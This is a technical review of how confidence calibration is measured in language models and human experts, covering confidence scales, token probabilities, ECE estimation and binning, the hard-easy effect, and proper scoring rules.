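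$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71. Papers call both "token probability."

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that token probability is the only common confidence signal that nobody has to elicit or interpret. But it is the probability of a particular wording of an answer. Suppose a model would reply "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4. It would name Paris at least 90% of the time, yet neither reply has a probability above 0.5. Questions with a one-token answer largely avoid this problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gets its forecasts from the probabilities of the tokens "YES" and "NO".

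To measure confidence by answer agreement, researchers run the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the generation, and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence score. If 15 of 20 runs give "B", the confidence is 75%. This method can overstate confidence because a stable answer may still be uncertain. A doctor who thinks pneumonia is 70% likely, for example, will name it every time, which would count as 100% confidence.

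Some researchers combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) averages all the forecasts a model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model had a 50% chance of writing "70%", a 30% chance of writing "60%" and a 20% chance of writing "80%", the forecast is 69%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly averages over the first digit after "0.", counting each digit as the midpoint of its interval. A 9 counts as 0.95, so the resulting confidence can't exceed 0.95.

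Among the readout methods, a model's written confidence number is closest to what a human expert provides. Doctors don't have token probabilities, and a doctor who answered the same question 20 times would remember the earlier answers. A hospital that wants to know which signal better predicts errors can still reasonably compare a model's token probabilities with doctors' stated confidence. But that comparison can't show whether the model or the doctors are better at reporting their own uncertainty, because only the doctors reported theirs.

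The numbers a model writes can also refer to different things. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) asks models for the probability of an event and then, on another scale from 0 to 1, for their confidence in that probability. For a coin toss, sensible answers would be 0.5 and then a number near 1. An analyst who scored the second number against the outcome would wrongly conclude that the model was severely overconfident.

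### Changing the scale

Most researchers who ask a model to state its confidence as a number use a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang tested whether the choice of scale matters. Their six main models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. The questions came from three datasets: 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each model gave an answer and then a whole number for its confidence.

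On the standard scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini reported a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale's fineness, from 0–5 up to 0–100, and measured "metacognitive efficiency", which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability at the task. They count every report above a cutoff as high confidence. If $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence and $F$ the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

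$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model with high confidence in 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has a meta-d′ of about 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. Dividing by d′, the corresponding measure for the task itself, gives the efficiency. If d′ is 1.25, the efficiency is 0.8. A value of 1 means that the confidence reports capture all the available information, and 0 means that they capture none.

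Efficiency was highest on the 0–20 scale, averaging 0.82 across the six models and an older Llama model, compared with 0.76 on 0–100 and 0.70 on 0–5. Every model did significantly better on 0–20 than on 0–100, while accuracy barely changed. The table shows ECE for four of the scales, with efficiency in brackets.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 (0.84) | 0.05 (0.95) | 0.08 (0.92) | 0.16 (0.69) |
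| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 (0.68) | 0.11 (0.79) | 0.15 (0.74) | 0.19 (0.58) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.12 (0.78) | 0.08 (0.89) | 0.11 (0.82) | 0.18 (0.63) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.14 (0.71) | 0.10 (0.83) | 0.13 (0.76) | 0.19 (0.59) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 (0.72) | 0.11 (0.84) | 0.13 (0.78) | 0.21 (0.55) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.19 (0.55) | 0.15 (0.68) | 0.17 (0.62) | 0.24 (0.43) |

Asking for confidence on a 0–20 scale instead of a 0–100 scale lowers ECE by 0.02 to 0.04, which is enough to change how two models compare. When both use the same scale, GPT-5.2's ECE is 0.03 lower than Llama 4 Maverick's, but if GPT-5.2 answers on 0–100 and Maverick on 0–20, both have an ECE of 0.08.

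The efficiency figures are less reliable than they look, because changing the scale also changes which answers count as high confidence. Dai and Wang put the cutoff for high confidence at 0.9 or 0.95 after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 0.9, only a 10 counts on the 0–10 scale, but any number from 91 up counts on the 0–100 scale. Their d′ is also calculated from the confidence reports, so it isn't an independent measure of ability. The 0–20 scale also does better on ECE, which doesn't use these cutoffs, although ECE has problems of its own when a model uses so few numbers. For GPT-5.2, the 0–20 scale's efficiency advantage was 0.03 under each of three prompt wordings and at each of three levels of randomness.

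Raising the bottom of the confidence scale from 0 to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 hurt every model. The models kept their answers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and only about 3 points on the 60–100 scale.

This causes trouble when the analyst converts the reports. Suppose a model writes 90 on both scales. The linear formula turns the 90 into 0.90 on the 0–100 scale, but on the 60–100 scale it gives

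$$\frac{90-60}{100-60}=0.75$$

If the model answers 85% of these questions correctly, the same answers and written number make it 5 points overconfident on one scale and 10 points underconfident on the other. To express 90% confidence on the 60–100 scale, it would have had to write 96.

On an irregular scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the models' reports fell clearly outside the range, and more than half were still multiples of five. A report of 50 on that scale converts to 1.34, which isn't a valid probability. Even replacing 0–100 with 0–97 lowered efficiency by 0.02 in all six models.

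Dai and Wang suggest that models write round numbers because such numbers are common in their training text. Token probabilities from two of the open models fit this explanation but don't prove it. On the 0–100 scale, more than 92% of the probability on the five most likely tokens was on multiples of five, compared with less than 70% on the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang also cite research that found five to seven categories work best for people, while the 0–20 scale, which worked best for the models, has 21. If both findings hold, giving doctors and models the same scale puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

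### Changing the text before the answer

Token probability avoids the choice of scale, but it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this dependence in 20 settings, using five open models on four question-answering datasets. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model gave a short answer and wrote the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the written probability and the verdict on correctness fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after different lead-in texts, including the question alone and the full prompt that had produced the answer.

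With only the bare question as the prompt, written confidence and token probability differed in expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.304 in absolute value. Switching to the full prompt changed this gap by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself, and reversed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings.

The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt. It was too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the full prompt. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308), because large overestimates replaced equally large underestimates.

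This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so "Paris" on its own is an improbable reply even if every sentence would have named Paris. Most of the change appeared when Kim and Kang added an instruction that asked for only a short guess and did not mention confidence.

The full prompt also changed the ranking of the answers by token probability. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the full prompt, while that of the written numbers stayed at 0.702. A strictly increasing conversion could not have caused this rise, because it preserves the ranking and therefore the AUROC.

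The bare question may be an unfair baseline for answers that a different prompt produced. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead, switching to the full prompt changed the ECE gap by only 0.113, and no reversal was statistically clear. The effect was also small for most models on multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. However, it was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and published studies do read token probabilities in different contexts. Of the 15 methods Kim and Kang reviewed from twelve papers, six used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, five used one that did, and for the other four the papers did not state the context.

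When Kim and Kang gave the models an answer to rate, the models' written confidence depended more on how a correct answer was worded than on whether the answer was correct. On trivia questions, replacing another accepted form of the correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114. The standard form received only 0.074 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer.

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for anyone who reports such comparisons:

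| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and generation settings that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | That the token probability and the correctness verdict both refer to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | All the text before the answer, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts |
| Token aggregation | How the researchers combined the tokens' probabilities |
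| Correctness rule | How they decided which answers were right, and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE |
| Estimator | The method and bins behind the ECE |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals for the gap, with no winner named unless they exclude zero |
| Supplied answer | The source and exact wording of any answer the model had to rate |

The rule for marking answers correct is easy to overlook, but it can affect measured calibration. With the bare question as the prompt, accepting only exact matches with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181, even though the confidence scores stayed the same.

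### Medical questions

Medical exams mostly avoid the problem of wording because the answer is usually a single letter. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. In one prompt, they asked for both the letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and they also recorded the letter's token probability.

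Token probability ranked the answers better than written confidence did for every model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 and 0.70 for the written numbers. One reason is that the written numbers hardly varied. GPT-3.5's typical confidence was 100, whether it was right or wrong, so most of its answers were tied.

Token probability's advantage in calibration is less clear. It usually had the lower calibration error, but for some of the larger models written confidence had the lower error. Bentegeac and colleagues also interpret their Brier scores as calibration, and for GPT-4o these were 0.10 for written confidence and 0.09 for token probability. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so its written confidence scored no better than writing "89%" every time would have (0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098).

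In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared written confidence with answer agreement. They ran 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times each through four models. Each cell in the table gives the ECE, followed by the AUROC, for one of three measures: the average written confidence in the most common answer, the share of runs that gave this answer, and a combined score that multiplies the two.

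| Model | Written confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.284, 0.636 | 0.304, 0.668 | 0.192, 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.216, 0.661 | 0.168, 0.790 | 0.122, 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.172, 0.659 | 0.206, 0.740 | 0.098, 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 0.436, 0.592 | 0.413, 0.577 | 0.356, 0.629 |

Written confidence was better calibrated than agreement for Claude and GPT-5 and worse for the other two, though with 94 cases most of these differences are well within the margin of error. If only the first written number is used, Claude's written confidence is worse calibrated than agreement, with an ECE of 0.340. But the first written number applies to Claude's first answers, which were right 49% of the time, while agreement applies to its most common answers, which were right 55% of the time. The second item in Kim and Kang's checklist is meant to prevent this mistake of comparing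 methods on different answers.

The combined score has the lowest ECE for all four models, partly because of how it is calculated. If 12 of 20 runs choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, the combined score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The product of two shares is never higher than either one, and lowering confidence improves calibration for almost any overconfident model. Lower confidence alone doesn't explain the score's higher AUROC. However, Han and colleagues devised the score on the same 94 cases and say it needs outside validation. They also had data on human answers, with a median accuracy of 59% per case, but no human confidence ratings, so they couldn't test whether the models were better calibrated than radiologists.

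Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical questions and used a second prompt to get a confidence score from 0 to 100. ECE was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.060) and GPT-5 (0.063), and highest for GPT-4o (0.127). Boie and colleagues warn that such differences may partly reflect how each model uses the scale. The gap of 0.003 between the top two is much smaller than the improvement of 0.02 to 0.04 that Dai and Wang found when they changed the scale. The second prompt was also confusing because it asked the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain".

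In another format, the model divides 100% among the possible answers. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, used this format to test 12 models on 655 exam questions and two rewordings of each. GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points, with 74% accuracy and 63% average confidence. The older GPT-4 was overconfident by 18 points, with 66% accuracy and 84% average confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking for a full distribution over the candidate answers lowered the Brier score and ECE on several datasets but raised both for one small model on difficult mathematics problems.

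GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points in one of these medical studies, and had an ECE of 0.127 in another and 0.436 in a third. The format can't explain all of the variation, because the questions also differed and the ultrasound cases were much harder for the model. Anyone comparing GPT-4o's calibration with that of doctors would first have to specify which of these figures they mean.

### Newer models and forecasts

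Most of this evidence comes from question answering, and much of it from small or old models. Kim and Kang tested models that did no reasoning before they answered, and Bentegeac and colleagues chose their models in May 2024. Dai and Wang tested the most recent models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but newer models have since surpassed both.

Token probabilities are often unavailable for the leading commercial models, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* could not apply its YES/NO method to GPT-5.1. Researchers who compare such models with human experts will often have to choose between written numbers and agreement.

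Training can also change the results even when the prompt stays the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested additional training meant to improve written confidence. When the written confidence was averaged across runs that agreed on an answer, this training lowered ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of tasks and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. A finding about one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

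In forecasting, a model estimates the probability of an event in the world, rather than the probability that its own answer is correct, as on exam questions. The usual prompt is also similar to what human forecasters see. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), for instance, asks models for "a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%".

The information in the prompt can also change a forecast. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models including GPT-5 forecast questions from the prediction market Kalshi with news sources, market prices, both or neither in the prompt. Adding news improved the average Brier score, but the benefit varied with the type of event. Models given market prices mostly stayed close to them but avoided extreme probabilities, and Llama 4 Scout rarely came near certainty even when the market price did. That comparison covered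 only events that happened, so it can't show whether the models or the market were better calibrated.

When a model has seen market prices, its forecasts partly repeat the judgment of human traders. If those forecasts are well calibrated, the traders' judgment may be part of the reason.

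## How calibration error depends on bins, sample size and difficulty

Even when a person and a model answer in the same format, their calibration errors may not be comparable, because expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the number of answers, how the analyst groups them and how hard the questions were.

ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, with average confidence $\bar p_k$ and a share $f_k$ of right answers, the formula for $K$ bins is

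$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,|f_k-\bar p_k|$$

Here is the calculation for an expert who answers 20 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.038 |

The ECE is 0.138. The expert's confidence averages about 79%, and the expert gets 75% of the answers right, so overall overconfidence is only 4 points. The ECE is larger because the underconfidence at 60% doesn't cancel the overconfidence at 80% and 95%.

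Most of that 0.138 could be due to chance, because a perfectly calibrated person who gave the same 20 confidence reports would have an expected ECE of 0.109.

### Sample size

Luck raises ECE because the formula ignores the sign of each difference. If a forecaster gives 50% to ten events that each have a 50% chance, the forecasts are perfect, but exactly five events will occur only about a quarter of the time. Four or six would give an ECE of 0.10, and three or seven would give 0.20. The average over all possible results is 0.123. In a bin whose events have probability $q$, the expected difference for a calibrated forecaster is roughly

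$$\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{\pi n_k}}$$

so it takes four times as many cases to halve it. The table gives the expected ECE of two perfectly calibrated forecasters. One always says 50%, and the other divides the forecasts equally among 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.

| Cases | Always 50% | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.335 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

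An expert with 100 cases will therefore have a measured ECE about ten times higher than a model with 10,000, even if both are perfectly calibrated and use the ten values equally often. Averaging many doctors' ECEs doesn't remove this bias, because chance inflates each one. Pooling the doctors' answers before binning reduces it, but one doctor's overconfidence can then cancel another's underconfidence.

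In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with people recruited online, who each answered only 10 yes-or-no reasoning questions. With so few answers, an ECE for any one participant would have been mostly noise. Sun and colleagues instead subtracted average accuracy from average confidence. Unlike ECE, this difference can be positive or negative, so chance errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

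### Corrections and equal numbers

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, estimate the part of ECE that comes from chance and subtract it. Their method treats the observed share of right answers in each bin as the true rate, simulates new results at that rate, and measures how much the simulated ECE exceeds the original on average. If seven of the ten events forecast at 50% occur, the ECE is 0.20, the simulated average is 0.211, and the corrected ECE is 0.189. If five occur, the ECE is zero and the corrected ECE is −0.126. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) accepts these negative values as a side effect of the correction. It recommends the corrected ECE for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use the uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often.

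The correction is only partial when there are few cases. Averaged over all possible results for the ten events, the corrected ECE is still about 0.07, although it should be zero. Kumar and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic.

Squared calibration error has an exact correction. If every forecast in a bin is $P_k$, the analyst uses

$$(f_k-P_k)^2-\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k-1}$$

which averages zero for a calibrated forecaster, however few cases there are (two is enough). *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a study of medical predictions, derives a correction of this kind and notes that meteorologists had already proposed it for the reliability term of the Brier score.

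Another approach is to draw many random sets of 100 cases from the model's 10,000, compute the ECE of each set, and compare the expert's ECE with theirs. The small sample then inflates the model's ECE as much as the expert's, provided both spread their answers over the scale in the same way. If they don't, a bias remains. In the table above, with 100 cases each, the forecaster who always says 50% has an expected ECE of 0.040, while the one who uses ten values has 0.104. Since models concentrate their reports on a few numbers, resampling can still favor a model over a person who uses the whole scale. An analyst can check for this by simulating outcomes with each respondent's reported probabilities as the true ones, which shows the ECE each would have had with perfect calibration.

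Scoring everyone on the same cases is simplest, but it can distort the sample. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable answer. This cut its set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. If the models gave unusable answers most often on the hardest questions, the remaining questions were easier on average than the original set.

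### Bins

With ten bins of equal width, every multiple of ten from 10% to 90% falls on a bin edge, and these are some of the numbers people and models use most. Suppose a model reports 85%, 90% and 95% on 100 answers each, and gets 85, 80 and 100 right. The ECE is 0.017 if the 90% answers share a bin with the 95% answers, because their errors partly cancel, and 0.050 if they share one with the 85% answers. Kim and Kang put edge values in the upper bin. Michael and colleagues put them in the lower bin in their formula but in the upper bin in their calibration plots. Michael and colleagues also give reports of exactly 100% their own bin, whereas Kim and Kang group them with everything from 90% up.

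Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence that canceled within the bin may no longer do so. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. When Dai and Wang increased the number of bins from 10 to 15 and then 20, GPT-5.2's ECE on knowledge questions rose from 0.082 to 0.095 and 0.102. Adding bins also leaves fewer cases in each one, which makes ECE more sensitive to chance. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias in estimated ECE and the number of bins that minimizes it.

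An analyst can also choose the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of answers. Dai and Wang used both methods, with ten bins each, on the same set of answers to those knowledge questions.

| Model | Scale | Equal-width bins | Equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

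With equal-width bins, the 0–20 scale lowers GPT-5.2's ECE by 0.028 and Maverick's by 0.033. With equal-count bins, it lowers each by only 0.003. So most of the 0–20 scale's calibration advantage on these questions depends on the binning method.

Equal-count bins work poorly, though, when many reports are the same number. If 42% of a model's reports are 95, those reports fill about four of the ten bins, and the analyst has to divide identical reports among them arbitrarily. When respondents use only a few numbers, giving each number its own bin avoids the problem.

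*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated data from image-recognition models to compare seven estimators, and found that equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins. The best method, particularly with few cases, chose the number of bins by assuming that accuracy rises with confidence. But image classifiers produce finely graded scores, so the ranking of estimators may not apply to coarse confidence reports such as 90, 95 and 100.

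Smooth estimators avoid fixed bins. A kernel estimator, for instance, estimates accuracy at each confidence level from all the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. Kim and Kang tried three alternatives to ten-bin ECE when comparing the calibration of models' written confidence with that of their token probabilities. Each changed the gap in calibration error between the two by 0.027 or less on average, and by 0.092 at most. The gaps averaged about 0.3, so these changes rarely affected which looked better calibrated. But a difference of 0.02 between a doctor and a model could easily disappear or reverse under a different measure.

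### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In two-choice general-knowledge tests, the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence occurs at about 75% accuracy.

Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Across all tests, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on the logic questions, where accuracy was 58.6%, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

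Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies difficulty and little else. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, estimates their age at death, and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

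They also measured how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as accuracy does as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means confidence hardly falls at all. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model. Stronger models have since replaced all 11 models tested.

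Difficulty affects comparisons with experts even when everyone answers the same questions, because those questions can be hard for the experts and easy for the model. Suppose doctors and a model are both calibrated at 75% accuracy, and their average confidence rises by 5 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. If the doctors get 55% of the questions right, they will be 65% confident on average and look overconfident by 10 points. If the model gets 95% right, it will be 85% confident on average and look underconfident by 10 points.

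### Noise that looks like bias

In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) tried to explain why psychologists had reached contradictory findings. Researchers who grouped events by their true probability and averaged people's judgments usually found underconfidence. Those who grouped judgments by stated probability and counted how often the events happened usually found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and found both results in the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which only random error disturbs people's underlying judgments.

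For example, suppose there are 1,200 events, 400 each with a true chance of 10%, 50% and 90%. A judge always knows the true chance but writes it down correctly only half the time. Otherwise the judge writes a neighboring value, so a 10% or a 90% becomes 50%, and a 50% becomes 10% or 90% equally often.

The judge reports 90% for 200 of the 400 events that have a 90% chance of occurring, and 50% for the other 200. These reports average 70%, so the judge looks underconfident when events are grouped by true chance. But the judge also reports 90% for 100 of the events with a 50% chance. Of the 300 events with a 90% report, about 180 + 50 = 230 occur, or 77%, so the same judge looks overconfident when events are grouped by report.

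Juslin and colleagues argue that such artifacts explain most of the hard-easy effect on two-choice general-knowledge questions. One artifact is the scale-end effect described earlier. Another arises because overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so lucky guesses make a test look easier and the person less overconfident. To remove this link, they used half the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. Before these corrections, overconfidence in their own data fell by 0.63 points for each one-point rise in accuracy. Correcting for either artifact alone reduced this to about 0.4, and correcting for both reduced it to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. They warn that errors can build up when corrections are combined.

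They also attribute overconfidence to the way questions are chosen. In 95 samples of questions that researchers had picked in other ways, people were 73% confident and 64% accurate. In 35 samples drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world, people were 73% confident and 72% accurate. The random questions were easier, but that explains only part of the difference in overconfidence. Among samples with 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 percentage points for the picked questions and 5 for the random ones.

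Other researchers think some of the bias is real. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, developed a way to separate bias from noise and found clear overconfidence beyond what noise alone would produce. Two of them had helped propose the noise explanation. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in Judgment*, adds that some overconfidence remains after researchers fix the choice of questions. He also argues that proponents of the noise explanation use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain.

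The evidence supports a smaller human bias than older studies suggested, though probably not zero. The cause matters less to people who rely on the forecasts. If events that a doctor rates as 90% likely happen 77% of the time, patients face the same risk whether the doctor is biased or merely inconsistent.

### Whether the argument applies to models

Some of these artifacts can't explain the LifeEval result. Its true probabilities come from life tables, so lucky answers can't make a question look easier. Random slips are also an unlikely cause. To produce this result, models that knew the right probabilities would have to write a random number between 0% and 100% on about 61% of the hardest questions and 27% of the easiest. But when Sun and colleagues repeated their own test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time, and the confidence was nearly identical.

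A model can still make the same error every time it sees a given question but different errors on different questions. Across many questions, these errors have much the same statistical effect as noise. In LifeEval, the correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models, and the reasoning models had a much weaker hard-easy effect. The noise argument predicts this pattern, and Michael and colleagues favor that kind of explanation.

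Sun and colleagues' comparison with people gives a more direct test. Random error around calibrated beliefs normally makes accuracy change less than stated confidence. Their human participants fit this pattern. They were right 81% of the time when they said 100% and 54% of the time when they said 50%, so accuracy fell by about 5 points for every 10-point fall in confidence. For GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for the same fall in confidence. Random error can't easily explain such a steep fall, but it would follow if the models' stated confidence stayed within a narrow, high range while their chances of being right varied widely.

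Overall, the participants were 70% confident and 66% accurate. All five models were far more overconfident, including those with similar accuracy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

A hard-easy effect in both people and models is weak evidence that they judge uncertainty in similar ways. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle derives the mathematical conditions for the effect and concludes that all types of judges will show it in almost all realistic situations.

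## Which rescaled scores still reward honest probabilities

Forecasting contests usually rank people and models by an accuracy score such as the Brier score, which organizers often rescale to make it easier to read. Rescaling can't change forecasts already made, but forecasters who know the formula can adapt to it, and training a model to maximize the rescaled score has much the same effect. If the rescaled score is no longer proper, exaggerating may improve a forecaster's expected score, and a well-calibrated forecaster who responds to that incentive will become overconfident.

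### Multiplying and adding

Suppose $S(p,y)$ is the penalty for reporting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, and an organizer replaces it with $aS(p,y)+b$, where $a$ is positive. Someone who believes the event has probability $q$ expects a penalty of

$$E_q[aS(p,Y)+b]=a\,E_q[S(p,Y)]+b$$

Multiplying $S$ by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant doesn't change how reports rank by expected score, so the report that minimizes the expected value of $S$ also minimizes the expected rescaled score. If the honest report was the only best one before rescaling, it still is. *On a Reliable Peer-Review Process* (2012) gives the same proof for scores where higher is better. A negative $a$ turns a penalty into a reward, but honest reporting is still best as long as forecasters then aim for the highest score.

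The proof works because the average of $aS+b$ is $a$ times the average of $S$, plus $b$. Curved transformations don't have this property. For example, the average of several numbers' square roots is generally not the square root of their average.

Let $h$ be any smooth increasing function, applied to the Brier penalty on a single yes/no question. The expected result is $q\,h((1-p)^2)+(1-q)\,h(p^2)$, and its slope at the honest report $p=q$ is

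$$2q(1-q)\left[h'(q^2)-h'((1-q)^2)\right]$$

For a belief strictly between 0 and 1, an honest report can be best only if this slope is zero, so $h$ must be equally steep at the two penalties an honest forecaster might receive. For a belief of 70%, those penalties are 0.09 and 0.49. Reporting more than 70% lowers the expected rescaled penalty if $h$ is the square root, which is steeper at 0.09, and reporting less lowers it if $h$ is squaring, which is steeper at 0.49.

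| Penalty on one question | Best report for a belief of 70% |
|---|---|
| $B$, or $aB+b$ with $a>0$ | 70% |
| $\sqrt{B}$ | 100% |
| $B^2$ | 57% |
| $-\ln(1-\sqrt{B})$ | 70% |

The last row is the log score with its sign reversed. If the event occurs, $\sqrt B$ is $1-p$ and the penalty is $-\ln p$; if it doesn't, $\sqrt B$ is $p$ and the penalty is $-\ln(1-p)$. So a curved transformation can turn one strictly proper score into another.

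Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, say that only transformations of the score's value of the form $aS+b$ preserve propriety. This claim is too strong for yes/no questions, because their proof requires that a single forecast could receive any penalty in an interval, and a forecast on a yes/no question can receive only two.

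An increasing transformation of a score may or may not be proper. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) lists absolute error, the Brier score and the log score in a table. All three rise with the distance between forecast and outcome, but only the Brier and log scores are proper.

### Two Brier scales

The original 0-to-2 Brier score is twice the modern 0-to-1 score, so both are strictly proper and rank forecasters identically. The choice matters only when comparing scores from different papers, which may use different versions.

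*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the shorter scale, while *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of human geopolitical forecasters, uses the longer one. A forecast of 75% for something that happens scores 0.0625 on the shorter scale and 0.125 on the longer one. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) still uses the longer scale, for a competition between systems that combine people and machines.

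If experts score 0.30 in a paper of the second kind, their score is 0.15 on the scale used in papers of the first kind. That is better than a model's score of 0.20 on that scale, although the model seems more accurate before the conversion.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* scores its models from 0 to 1 and compares them with a superforecaster range of 0.15 to 0.20, taken from a 2015 book by Tetlock and Gardner. The comparison is valid only if the book's figures are also on the 0 to 1 scale, which needs checking. If they were on the 0 to 2 scale, the equivalent range would be 0.075 to 0.10, which is much harder to match.

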